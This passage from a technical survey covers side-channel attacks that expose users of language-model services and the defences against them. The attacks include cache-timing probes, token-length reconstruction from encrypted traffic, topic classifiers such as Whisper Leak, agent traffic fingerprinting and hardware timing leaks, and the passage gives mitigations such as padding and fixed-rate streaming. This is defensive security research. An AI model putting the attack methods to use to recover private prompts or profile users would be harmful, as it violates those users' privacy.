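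Selective sharing isolates only some prompts. SafeKV, by Chu and colleagues (2025), uses a classifier to find sensitive text and shares the rest. Sensitive text that the classifier misses has no protection. In Yan and Zhang's tests, up to 2.0% of attacks on SafeKV succeeded, compared with at most 1.0% when every user had a separate cache. CacheSolidarity, the compromise that Doudali tested, checks for suspicious reuse between users and then isolates the prompt openings involved. It offers no protection until it detects such reuse, and an attacker who needs only one guess may have finished by then.

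### Hiding hits by delaying replies

A server can also keep the shared cache and delay fast replies until they look like slow ones. Users no longer get faster replies, but the operator still saves GPU time. Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, tries to delay only the requests that look like an attack. It relies on the attacker having to try many continuations of the same opening to recover a secret.

Mirage counts new continuations of each opening that the operator has marked as sensitive. It lets a user's first new continuation through normally. If the same user quickly sends a second, Mirage holds back replies until about 97% of uncached requests would have started, plus a safety margin. It delays every token in a reply by the same amount, because holding back only the first would release the next few in a burst. It also shuffles replies that are ready at about the same time, which hides the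 order that attacks like PromptPeek depend on.

Across three models, Mirage reduced the success rates of three attacks from as much as 92.4% to at most 0.4%. It added less than a millisecond to public requests. A sensitive request took 150 milliseconds normally and 418 during an attack.

Yan and Zhang prove that a delayed request reveals at most δ bits about whether the guess was in the cache. Here δ measures how much the reply times of delayed hits differ from those of real misses, from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. They assume that Mirage counts every guess against the same sensitive opening and is already delaying its replies, and that the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing that the first token's timing doesn't.

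How much this guarantees depends on δ. Yan and Zhang derive an upper limit for it, but the limit includes two quantities that they did not measure separately: the error in estimating how long misses take, and the share of hits that are unusually slow. Instead, they trained a classifier to distinguish hits from misses and estimated from its score that δ is about 0.06. An attacker would then need about 17 requests per bit. But a classifier can only show that δ is at least a certain size, since a better one might find more. In another of their tests, a classifier that saw the timing of a whole reply scored 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. Their formula turns this into

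δ = 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.16,

or about six requests per bit. Both estimates are rough because the formula was designed for a different measure of accuracy. The proof is sound as a conditional statement, but Mirage's security in practice rests on measurements.

A bigger weakness is that Mirage doesn't delay the first guess. An attacker is unlikely to find a password in one guess, but may need only one to learn whether a particular patient's record is in use. An operator can delay the first request too, but then every sensitive request takes about 417 milliseconds.

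Attackers with several accounts are also difficult to stop. If Mirage counts each account separately, an attacker gets one guess without delay from every new account. If all users share one count, their requests delay each other's, and in one test this slowed 93% of legitimate requests. Even a single user who asks two different questions about the same private document in quick succession will trigger the delay.

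An attacker might also wait between guesses until the count has fallen. This succeeded in 76.5% of tests under conditions that Yan and Zhang consider unrealistic, including that the victim's prompt stays in the cache for hours. A prompt probably wouldn't stay that long on a busy GPU, but DeepSeek, for example, caches prompts on disk, where they could last longer.

I would choose salting for most services because it is simpler to check and also protects against the first guess. Mirage is more attractive when many users legitimately need the same long private text and the server is close to capacity.

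| Defence | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache or salt for each user | No matches with other users' prompts | The server reprocesses text that users have in common |
| Separate cache for each organisation | No matches with other organisations' prompts, but colleagues and customers of the same gateway remain exposed | Less reprocessing |
| Salt added after a common opening | No matches with other users' private text; the opening remains exposed | An estimated 7% of the time saved, in Addagada's example; needs modified software |
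| Larger blocks | Nothing, though free text becomes much harder to guess | Fewer partial matches |
| SafeKV | Protection only for text that its classifier recognises as sensitive | Reprocessing of that text |
| CacheSolidarity | Protection only after it notices suspicious reuse | Reprocessing of the openings it isolates |
| Mirage | A limit on what delayed replies reveal, if its assumptions hold; the first guess is exposed | Delays for sensitive openings with several new continuations |

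### Caches that match by meaning

A semantic cache stores finished answers and reuses them for questions with a similar meaning. If one user asks for "suggestions for a comedy movie" and another asks the server to "recommend a comedy movie", both may get the same answer. A hit avoids running the model, so it is much easier to detect than a prefix-cache hit. The attacker also doesn't need to guess the victim's exact words.

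Song and colleagues attacked GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, with its default settings and distinguished hits from misses with 81.4% accuracy in one attempt and 95.4% after five. Yan and Zhang filled a similar cache with questions about medical topics, and hits were about 70 to 450 milliseconds faster than misses. Their attacker identified which of 40 topics a victim had asked about in 54% to 62% of tests, compared with 2.5% by guessing. A version of Mirage that counts how many different subjects a user asks about reduced this to between 1% and 3%.

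Salting does not work for a semantic cache, as Addagada points out, because the cache compares meanings instead of looking for an exact match. The operator has to give each user a separate index of stored questions. Song and colleagues suggest removing personal details before the search, which added about 4% to the running time in preliminary tests. This could hide a name, but not the fact that someone asked about a rare disease. A shared semantic cache can also leak information to users who don't measure response times. If a stored answer repeats details from the first user's question, the next user with a similar question may receive them.

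### Requests in the same batch

Servers often process several customers' requests in one batch. In most models, one request does not affect another's result apart from small rounding differences. Mixture-of-experts models with *expert-choice routing* are an exception, because each expert processes only the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch, up to a fixed number.

Suppose an expert accepts two tokens and an attacker sends two, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5. If the victim's token scores 0.7, it displaces the attacker's second token, and the attacker's reply changes. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona et al., 2024) uses this effect to read prompts. When the attacker's guess is identical to the victim's text so far, the two tokens have exactly the same score. PyTorch's routine for picking the highest scores breaks such ties predictably, so the attacker can confirm the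 guess from the reply.

The attack took about 100 requests per token on a two-layer version of the Mixtral model. The attacker must repeatedly get requests into the same batch as the victim's, which would be difficult on a large service. The content of the reply leaks the information, so adding delays would not help. A developer can prevent the leak by making each expert select only among the tokens of one request. Models in which each token selects its own experts also avoid the problem, as long as experts don't reject tokens when full.

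### Filters that remember past queries

Searching for adversarial examples usually involves sending many almost identical images, so some services try to detect it by remembering past queries and rejecting new ones that are too similar. Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) point out in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that such a filter can expose other people's queries. If it compares each new query with past queries from all users, an attacker can submit a photograph and learn from a rejection that someone has already sent it.

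A separate memory for each account would stop this, but an attacker could then avoid detection by spreading a search over many accounts. The operator has to decide which risk matters more. I think the leak is the greater danger for a service that handles medical images.

Mirage also keeps a count of past queries. If all users share one count, an unusually slow reply to someone's first request could reveal that other people have recently used the same private opening. Yan and Zhang assume in their tests that the attacker cannot learn the count.

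### Conversation history in a recurrent state

Some newer models, including versions of Qwen and Granite, replace part of the growing store of keys and values with a *recurrent state*, a fixed-size set of numbers that the model updates with every token. A server may keep this state to continue a conversation later, and may move it between machines.

*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* measures how much someone could learn from a small part of a model's recurrent state. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-2B invented private details about fictional people, then read 8,192 of the state's 4.7 million numbers at reduced precision. From these, a simple classifier identified a fact with four possible values for 83.6% of people in one run and 89.1% in another, compared with 25% by guessing. It identified a secret word, also one of four, less often, for 43.0% and 33.6% of people.

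Some of the information remained after the subject changed. After 24 further turns about public matters, the classifier still identified the fact for 42.2% of people, compared with 21.1% in control conversations where the researchers had replaced the fact. The state also continued to influence the model. The researchers gave pairs of fictional people different rules for how the model should respond, then replaced one person's state with the other's. In all 384 tests, this shifted the model towards the other person's rule.

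In a test with comments by 300 synthetic authors, a classifier estimated the author's age with an average error of 6.56 years. Always guessing the median age gave an error of 11.30 years.

An ordinary customer cannot read the state directly, so the researchers also tried to estimate age from the power use of a shared GPU, which an account without special privileges could read. The average error was 9.64 years, compared with 11.33 for guessing the median age every time. The improvement is small, and the account needed permission to add text to the victims' sessions, which few services would give a stranger. The greater risk is a server that protects the stored state less than the prompt, or lets one user's session start from another's state.

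The researchers advise operators to restrict access to the state as strictly as access to the prompt, and to clear or recompute it between sessions. Deleting a message from the visible history does not remove its influence on the state, because each number in the state combines information from many tokens. The server has to rebuild the state from the remaining text.

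## Checking what encrypted traffic reveals

Separate caches prevent customers from testing guesses about each other's prompts, but they don't stop an eavesdropper, who only records encrypted packets. When a service streams its reply, the size, timing and number of these packets depend on how long each token is, how quickly the model produced it and how many tokens there are.

### Why encryption hides words but not their length

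Web services encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS. The ciphers it usually relies on combine every byte of a message with one byte of a secret stream, so

encrypted size = original size + C,

where C is a constant. Ciphers that work in blocks round the size up, typically to a multiple of 16 bytes, which hides only small differences.

The size of a complete document reveals little about its wording, but streaming reveals much more because each packet may carry a single token. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* (2024) shows packets from a reply about Portugal. The packet with the token "Port" had 95 bytes, and the next, with "ug", had 93. Each contained 91 bytes of fixed data plus one byte per letter.

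With the same 91 bytes of overhead, the sentence "I need more details about your rash." would produce these packets:

| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, including the leading space | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Packet size in bytes | 92 | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 92 |

An eavesdropper can learn the overhead by using the service and examining their own packets, then subtract it from the sizes of other users' packets. Some services repeated the whole reply so far in every message, which would give sizes of 92, 97, 102, 110 and so on. The differences between consecutive sizes reveal the same token lengths.

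### Turning lengths back into sentences

Many sentences share the same token lengths. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so "She has a ____ and a _____" has nearly 800,000 possible completions. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) narrowed down such possibilities by training language models to translate token lengths into text. Their attack came two years before the one on the detokenizer and needed no access to the victim's computer.

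The attack splits the sequence at tokens of length one, which are nearly always punctuation because even the word "a" normally has a leading space. One model reconstructs the first segment, and another reconstructs each later segment, using the previous reconstruction as context. The team trained both models on about 550,000 GPT-4 replies, whose stock phrases and predictable openings made the task easier. In the team's example, the reconstruction "I need some details about your rash" has one wrong word, which is the right length.

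Weiss and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 replies and scored how similar each reconstruction was in meaning to the original. The similarity was above 0.9 for 27% of opening segments and above 0.5 for 53%. At 0.5, most people in a survey thought the reconstruction gave away the topic. These figures cover only the opening segments, although the abstract presents them as shares of whole responses. Of the complete replies, 9% scored above 0.9 and 38% above 0.5, and about 1% were reconstructed exactly.

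The lower threshold can accept reconstructions that get important details wrong. One that passed replaced "liver function" with "sleep patterns" in a sentence about alcohol's effects. An attacker would learn that the conversation was about alcohol and health, but would be wrong about the specific health concern. The success rate for openings fell from 53% to 28% on subjects missing from the training data.

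On real traffic without extra grouping of tokens, the attack passed the lower threshold for 38% of openings from ChatGPT in a browser and 41% from Microsoft's Copilot. The rate fell to 18% on OpenAI's API, the interface for other companies' software, because the API sent tokens in pairs. Cloudflare reproduced the published examples but found that accuracy varied widely with the prompt and the model. Its engineers also pointed out that the attacker cannot check a reconstruction against the real text.

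### Recognising a topic

An eavesdropper can find out which users discuss a forbidden subject without reading their words. In *Whisper Leak*, two Microsoft researchers trained classifiers to recognise questions about whether money laundering is legal. They wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. The classifiers received only the sequence of packet sizes and the time gaps between packets. The researchers held back 20 versions of the question for testing.

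Each classifier's score combines its precision at every level of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50% on this data. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Packet sizes usually contributed more than timing. For Mistral Large, a classifier using only sizes scored 100.0%, and one using only timing scored 64.3%.

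These scores come from a test in which nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. The topic would be rare in real traffic, which makes the attacker's task much harder. If about one conversation in 10,000 concerns the topic, a classifier that catches 99% of such conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about 100 innocent conversations for each correct one. Its accuracy would be 99%, lower than the 99.99% of a program that flagged nothing, and its precision would be about 1%.

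With 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic, a recall of r and a false-alarm rate of f,

precision = r / (r + 10,000 f).

An eavesdropper who is content to catch 20% of the target conversations, and wants at least half of the flagged ones to be correct, needs a false-alarm rate of no more than one in 50,000. The researchers estimated precision at this ratio for every model. Some of the results were:

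| Model and provider | Tokens per message | Precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Microsoft Azure | 1.0 | 100% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus, Alibaba | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 6.0 | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 17.7 | 100% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
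| Nova Lite, Amazon | 2.2 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

For seventeen models, estimated precision was 100% at 20% recall, and for eight it was still 100% at 50% recall. GPT-4o-mini did much worse on OpenAI's own service than on Azure, so the leak depends heavily on the serving software as well as the model.

The precision figures of 100% are uncertain. The drop from 100% to 10.5% fits a test with about 2,343 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total. One false alarm in 2,343 is equivalent to 4.27 in 10,000, and 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) is 10.5%. A precision of 100% therefore seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in a test of this size. At 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.13%, which would reduce precision at 20% recall to 1.5%. Even if the classifier had raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, precision could be as low as about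 7%. The researchers call the figures projections and advise reading them conservatively.

The topic was also unusually narrow. All 100 versions of the question are almost the same, so the replies probably resemble each other closely. A government looking for any conversation about protests would have to recognize far more varied replies, and the researchers did not test such a broad topic.

Other factors favour the eavesdropper. When the researchers collected 121,111 conversations with one model, the classifiers kept improving as the training data grew. People also return to subjects that matter to them, and a classifier with an independent 20% chance of catching each conversation has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. A second alarm for the same user would also make a false alarm less likely, unless the user regularly asks about something else that produces similar traffic.

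### Timing that follows the text

Even if all packets are the same size, their timing can depend on the text. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all in a single pass, which takes much less time than generating them one at a time. The large model keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first one it rejects, supplies the next token itself, and the process starts again, so the number of tokens produced per pass depends on the text.

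If the small model drafts four tokens per round, each round produces between one and five tokens. A list of weekdays is easy to predict, so it might arrive in groups of 5, 5 and 4 tokens, while an unusual surname and a drug dosage might arrive in groups of 1, 2, 1, 1 and 3. The server sends each round's tokens almost together, so an eavesdropper can often count them.

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) showed that the timing of encrypted packets can identify a prompt. On open-source systems, they recorded 100 replies to each of two prompts and fitted a simple statistical model to the gaps between packets. They could then tell which prompt had produced a new reply almost every time. They limited replies to 150 tokens so that total length could not give the prompt away. Also on open-source systems, they could distinguish topics such as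 medical advice and programming with over 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish particular messages or identify the user's language.

Their formal test makes the two possibilities equally likely, so the problem of rare topics applies here too. They also recovered phone and credit card numbers from prompts, but only on open-source systems where the attacker could add text to the victim's requests and time many replies. They reported the attack to OpenAI in January 2024 and to Anthropic in April.

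*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wei and colleagues that also found a recognisable pattern from speculative decoding. In their own tests, Zhang, Wu and colleagues asked chatbots medical questions with ten possible labels and gave a classifier only the number of tokens that arrived together. It picked the right label in 73.3% of cases for DeepSeek's website, which uses a related technique, and 77.7% for a vLLM server with speculative decoding. For GPT-4o's API, it was right in 11.0% of cases, about as often as guessing.

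An operator can close this leak by turning speculative decoding off, but it can double a model's speed.

The length of a reply can also reveal a secret. *Time Will Tell*, a 2024 study by Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie that *Whisper Leak* describes, estimates the number of tokens in a reply from the total response time. That number can depend on the language of a translation or the category a classifier chose. If a model takes 20 milliseconds per token, a 100-token translation finishes in 2 seconds and a 180-token translation in 3.6 seconds. A medical classifier that explains worrying results at greater length would reveal them through its longer response times.

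A developer can keep the length of a classifier's response from revealing the result by having the model return a fixed-length code and letting the user's device display the matching explanation. For free text, the service has to pad the response's total length and duration.

### How well the defences work

*Whisper Leak* measured three defences on GPT-4o-mini, which benefited less from grouping tokens than most models did. The scores below are on the same scale as before, where guessing scores about 50%. The estimated waiting times assume 20 milliseconds per token.

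| Defence | Measured score | What still leaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% before, 92.9% after | Timing, number of packets, average token length | Some extra traffic |
| Fixed-size packets | Not tested directly; 57.6–85.4% from timing alone, depending on the model | Timing and number of packets | Every packet as large as the largest |
| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% before, 94.8% after | Size and timing of each group | 80 ms wait for each group to fill |
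| Extra fake packets | 98.1% before, 93.3% after | Part of the original pattern | Two to three times the traffic |
| Fixed-size packets at fixed intervals | Not measured | Total duration, unless padded | A short delay and filler traffic |
| No streaming | Not measured | Total length and time, unless padded | 8 s wait for a 400-token reply |

Random padding adds meaningless text of random length to each message. It hides the length of individual tokens well, but it is less effective at hiding the average token length over a long reply. If the padding is between 1 and 36 characters, with every length equally likely, its standard deviation is 10.4 characters, so a three-letter difference in one token is hard to see. But over a 400-token reply, the uncertainty in the average falls to 10.4 / √400, or about half a character. An eavesdropper could then tell a reply with many long words from one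 with mostly short words. Random padding also leaves the number and timing of packets unchanged.

Precision at a realistic rate may be low despite the remaining score of 92.9%. In the main experiment, the classifier scored 93.4% on the same model on Azure without this defence, but its estimated precision was only 2.3% when it caught a tenth of the target conversations. This supports the researchers' view that padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, although they did not publish the precision after padding. They also work for Microsoft, which sells the service they tested.

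Grouping helped most of the other models more, and the researchers concluded that five tokens per message removed most of the risk for them. But Alibaba's models already sent about 4.4 tokens per message and were still among those exposed. Larger groups leak less but make the text appear in jerks. With 55 tokens per message, as in one Gemini model, the first words would be delayed by about a second while the rest of the group was generated. Adding fake packets lowered the score based on packet sizes from 90.0% to 72.1% for one Grok model but did not lower it for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

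Sending packets of one size at fixed intervals is the only streaming defence in the table that meets the requirement of equal traces for equal public parameters. The server puts new tokens in a buffer and empties it on a fixed schedule:

```
# before
for token in reply:
    send(token)

# after
every 100 ms, from the request until the padded end:
    text = buffer.take(max_bytes=100)     # may be empty
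    send(pad(text, packet_size=256))
```

The schedule must start as soon as the request arrives, because the delay before the first token reveals how long the prompt took to process and possibly whether it hit the prefix cache. After the response ends, the server must keep sending filler until the next permitted duration. The server should add padding after the text is in its final encoded form and should not compress the result. Cloudflare's example pads with the alphabet in order, which compression would shrink to a few bytes.

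*Whisper Leak* warns that constant-rate traffic needs much more bandwidth and adds delay. For text, the bandwidth may not be a problem. A service that sends 50 tokens per second, each in its own 95-byte packet, uses 4,750 bytes per second, nearly all of it overhead. The schedule above uses 2,560 bytes per second because it sends fewer packets. Its main drawbacks are a delay of up to 100 milliseconds and a connection that stays open after the reply has ended. The schedule still needs to be tested, because a busy server may miss it when the model falls behind.

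The user's prompt needs padding too. It normally travels in one message, so its encrypted size reveals its length. The application on the user's device has to add this padding, because the server receives the message only after the eavesdropper has seen it.

### What providers have done

Weiss and colleagues informed the affected companies in early 2024. Most fixed their systems within the first month, but Anthropic, Perplexity, Writesonic and CKSource did not answer repeated messages over six weeks. Cloudflare announced in March 2024 that it had added random padding to responses from the models it hosts and from its gateway for other providers' models.

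The *Whisper Leak* researchers notified the providers of all 28 models in June 2025. *Whisper Leak* reports that OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers, which the paper does not name, declined for various reasons or never replied. In its announcement of *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft said it had verified Azure's fix and no longer considered the remaining risk practical. It described Mistral's fix as similar.

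According to OpenAI's API documentation, the service adds random characters to streamed messages by default. Developers who trust the network between their application and OpenAI can save bandwidth by setting `include_obfuscation` to false. A reviewer should therefore search the code for this setting and check that it isn't false.

Some providers use stronger protection on their own websites than on their APIs. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites grouped tokens and padded packets to several thousand bytes. Of seven common types of deployment, they considered only these websites fully defended. Anthropic had been silent in 2024, so it seems to have protected its website after that. Zhang and colleagues also wrote that only Cloudflare explicitly claimed to pad API traffic, which conflicts with OpenAI's documentation and the dates in *Whisper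 Leak*. They may have collected their information before OpenAI's change.

### Applications that undo the protection

A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model has two connections to protect, one from the provider to the company's server and one from that server to the user. The provider's padding protects only the first. If the company's server removes the padding and streams the text token by token, an eavesdropper near the user sees the original token lengths.

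Zhang and colleagues found that popular tools for building chat interfaces, including Next.js and FastChat, did not support padding. In their tests, a classifier used the length of the text in each packet to choose among ten medical labels. It chose correctly in 73.0% of cases on GPT-4o's API, where most packets carried two tokens. Its accuracy was 92.0% on a chatbot built on GPT with Next.js and 91.6% on a self-hosted chatbot behind simulated upstream padding.

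In one experiment, an attacker tried to reconstruct whole conversations after using the same application as the victim and saving thousands of conversations with the traffic each one produced. The attacker looked up saved conversations whose traffic resembled the victim's, used a language model to write a reply that fit the observed lengths, and then guessed the prompt. The attacker could also send the guess to the application, compare the resulting traffic with the victim's, and try again. On average, the attack recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation.

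The medical and legal prompts followed fixed forms and covered known sets of topics, which made them easier to reconstruct than ordinary conversation. But many professional applications use similar forms, so the result is relevant to clinics and law firms. A developer can check an application by recording its traffic at the user's end. If the packet sizes vary with the words on the screen, the application needs its own padding, whatever the provider does.

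### Traffic from AI agents

An AI agent, a program in which a model plans steps and uses tools to carry out a task, produces more varied traffic than a chatbot. It may call the model, search the web, wait for a program to finish and call the model again. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) used these patterns to identify which agent someone was running. It also linked agents to the kinds of people likely to use them, so the agents a person runs could reveal something about that person. Its classifier reached a score of 0.866, where 1 means perfect precision and recall.

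*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on ordinary conversations with attacks on teams of agents. The conversation tests used ten open models and 60 prompts in six categories, such as programming, summaries and logic puzzles. The classifier used only the reply's traffic and was tested on prompts that were not in its training data. It identified the right category in 67.4% of cases (the abstract gives 76.7%), compared with 16.7% by guessing. Using only the size of the user's request gave 51.7% accuracy, because summary requests contained much more text than the others.

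The teams of agents worked on ten types of task, including contract analysis, medical questions and bug fixing. A classifier identified the type of task from the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model in about 85% of cases, compared with 10% by guessing. Without any information about packet or message sizes, it was still right in 54.0% to 58.7% of cases. Making all packets the same size would therefore still leave a substantial leak, because the number of rounds and the pauses between them also depend on the task. With traffic from only one agent in the team, the classifier was right in 66.5% to 78.0% of cases.

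These conditions favoured the attacker. The classifier only had to choose among ten tasks and was given the start and end of each recording. All the agents used one small model on the team's own server, and the recordings came from inside that machine, without normal internet delays. A classifier trained on agents that talked directly to each other was much less accurate on agents that worked through a central planner, and vice versa. With all features, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. Since the team hosted every model itself, its results don't show how well the fixes at OpenAI, Mistral or Microsoft work in 2026.

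*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* treats this kind of analysis as an attack, but employers can use it too. *ANT* (2026) provides a dataset for inferring what agents do from user-side traffic, so that organisations can find unapproved or risky agents without reading their messages. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) is more sceptical, because an employer would need a recording point on the network and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and would get only a probability, without learning which program or employee was responsible. Logs on employees' computers can show which program contacted a model and what it did next. An outside eavesdropper has no such logs, so these drawbacks don't make the attack less attractive to them.

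Padding an agent's traffic is harder than padding a chat's, because a task can last for hours and involve many connections. An operator can keep the exchanges between agents and the model off the public network by running both in the same data centre. It can also send the user fixed-size progress updates on a fixed schedule. Anyone watching the data centre's connection can still observe the agent's visits to outside websites, because the operator doesn't control the size and timing of those websites' replies.

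## Leaks that remain in the hardware

A program can run the same instructions at the same addresses for every input and still leak, because the numbers it processes differ. Some instructions take longer for certain numbers, some chips do less work for zeros, and some memory encryption turns equal data into equal ciphertext. A programmer can work around some of these effects, but others need a change to the chip.

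### Numbers too small for fast arithmetic

Many processors take much longer to calculate with *subnormal* numbers, which are so close to zero that the floating-point format stores them with fewer significant digits. In the common four-byte format, positive subnormal numbers range from about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ to just under 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸. In *On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing* (2015), Andrysco and colleagues used this timing difference to read another website's pixels through Firefox. Their page applied an image filter to the other site's content, and the filter ran more slowly when a pixel's colour produced subnormal numbers.

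Language models can produce subnormal numbers in softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. Softmax subtracts the highest score from every score and takes the exponential of each result. A token 50 points below the highest score gets e⁻⁵⁰, about 1.9 × 10⁻²², an ordinary number. A token 90 points below gets e⁻⁹⁰, about 8.2 × 10⁻⁴⁰, which is subnormal, and a token more than about 104 points below gets zero. The number of slow operations can therefore depend on the text. Such wide gaps may be rare in a given model, so a developer can count subnormal results on realistic prompts to see how much this matters.

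Most processors can treat subnormal numbers as zero. In PyTorch, one line turns this on:

```
torch.set_flush_denormal(True)
```

The call returns `False` if the processor doesn't support treating subnormal numbers as zero. The setting applies to a single thread, so the program should make the call before it starts its worker threads. The effect on results is negligible in the four-byte format. In the two-byte format float16, subnormal numbers are those below about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ in magnitude, so treating them as zero could discard useful values. Division and square roots can still take varying amounts of time on ordinary numbers, so a developer should test them on the processor that will run the model.

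Intel and Arm also offer modes that guarantee data-independent timing for a published list of instructions. Only the operating system can turn on Intel's mode, which was introduced with the Ice Lake generation, but an ordinary program can turn on Arm's. Both companies designed their lists mainly for cryptography, so the lists consist largely of integer, bitwise and encryption instructions. Neither guarantee covers ordinary floating-point addition and multiplication, which make up most of a neural network's computation on a CPU. A matrix instruction is covered only if its exact name is on the list for that processor.

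Models that store their numbers as integers benefit more from these modes, but they usually still calculate softmax and normalisation in floating point. Only chip makers can extend the guarantee to those steps.

### A matrix unit that powers down

Since the fourth generation of its Xeon server processors, Intel has included a matrix-multiplication unit, AMX, in each core. When AMX is idle, the processor switches off parts of it. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) measured how long one multiplication took after pauses of different lengths. It took about 50 clock cycles if the unit had just been in use, and 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles after progressively longer pauses. A program on the same core can therefore time its own multiplication to find out whether another program has used AMX recently.

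The team tested the attack on a small model that sent each input to one of two experts. The larger expert had 24 layers, and the team varied the size of the smaller one. The attack identified the chosen expert every time when the smaller one had 16 layers or fewer. Accuracy fell to 82% with 20 layers and to 46% with 22, slightly worse than guessing. Large mixture-of-experts models normally use experts of equal size, so the 100% figure is weak evidence that they are vulnerable.

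A second test used an image classifier that could stop early. The short and long paths took about the same total time, but the attack still distinguished them in 99.72% of cases.

Both models chose how much work to do according to the input, so neither followed the rules for input-independent code. Kalyanapu and colleagues argue that running every expert would not help, because the first useful multiplication would still wake the unit. Their argument seems wrong if the program runs every expert on AMX in a fixed order. The five durations they measured did not depend on the numbers multiplied, so the same sequence of multiplications should leave the unit in the same state for every input. They also list doing a fixed amount of work as a possible defence, but consider it impractical because a model that normally uses 2 of 16 experts could take up to eight times as long.

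Other defences control the unit's power state:

| Setting | Extra power | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Always fully on | 12% | None from waking the unit |
| Held at the first power-saving stage | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Held at the second stage | 5% | 11.1% |
| Held at the deepest stage | None | 35% |
| Reset when the core switches programs, under 10 times a second | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| The same reset, about 1,000 times a second | 11.6% | 30% |

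Intel would have to change the processor's microcode to hold AMX at a chosen stage. A programmer can approximate the "always on" setting by adding dummy multiplications, and the operating system can reset the unit between programs. Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that blocks the most serious variants on its servers.

An operator can also reserve whole cores for the model, which keeps ordinary co-resident processes off those cores' AMX units. This doesn't stop the host of a confidential virtual machine, because the host decides which programs share a core.

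### Faster answers for records with more zeros

Hardware that processes zeros faster can leak information even when the software runs every multiplication. *FEATUREBLEED* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) studies services that add private data to a request. For example, an insurer sends a patient's number to a medical service, which retrieves the patient's record, runs a model on it and returns only a category. The insurer never sees the record but can measure how long the reply takes.

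Different records produce different numbers of zeros inside the model, partly because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. In hospital data from Texas, records with one surgical procedure code produced 4% more zeros than records with another, and the model processed them faster. An attacker times queries about people whose details are known, trains a classifier on the timings, and then applies the classifier to the target.

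The classifier identified the correct one of ten procedures in 61% of cases on two kinds of Intel hardware and in 70.3% on an Nvidia A100 GPU. It identified the correct one of five marital statuses in 45.24% of cases, and the correct one of eleven organs in medical images in 25.09%. However, it also received the person's non-sensitive details and the model's answer, which alone may make some procedures, such as a caesarean section, easy to guess. Asher and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy without the timing, so these figures don't measure how much the hardware leaked.

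The cause is also uncertain. The team found that multiplying zeros used 12 nanojoules and multiplying large values used 15, and took this as evidence that AMX skips zeros. But a circuit that skips nothing would also use less energy on zeros, because fewer of its transistors switch.

Asher and colleagues expect the attack to work over a network. The timing differences they measured were typically 20,000 to 30,000 cycles, or about 7 to 10 microseconds at 3 GHz. Kalyanapu and colleagues found that delays on a nearby network connection varied by about the same amount. Averaging 100 replies would reduce that noise to about a tenth of the difference. Over an internet connection whose delay varies by 1 millisecond, the same precision would take about a million replies. Limiting repeated queries about one person would make the attack much harder.

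As with early exits, the service can delay every reply to match the slowest one. This added an average of 7.24% to the response time, whereas the team estimated that turning off zero-skipping would double it. Only the chip maker can make the multiplication take a fixed time. Intel and Nvidia confirmed the findings but said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, and recommended software defences.

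### Encrypted memory that repeats itself

Confidential virtual machines encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks. In AMD's version, the ciphertext depends on a secret key, the block's physical address and its contents (AMD, 2022). The same data gives different ciphertexts at different addresses, but always the same ciphertext at the same address. A host that can read the ciphertext can therefore tell whether a write changed the data. If it learns the ciphertext for zero at some address, it can recognise zero there later.

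A host that can see whether ciphertexts in memory change can undermine a standard technique for input-independent code. AMD gives the example of a conditional swap, which runs the same instructions and writes to the same two addresses whether or not it exchanges two values. If both ciphertexts stay the same, the host knows that the program did not swap the values, which can reveal one bit of a key. According to an AMD bulletin, researchers used this effect in 2021 to break constant-time cryptography on AMD processors.

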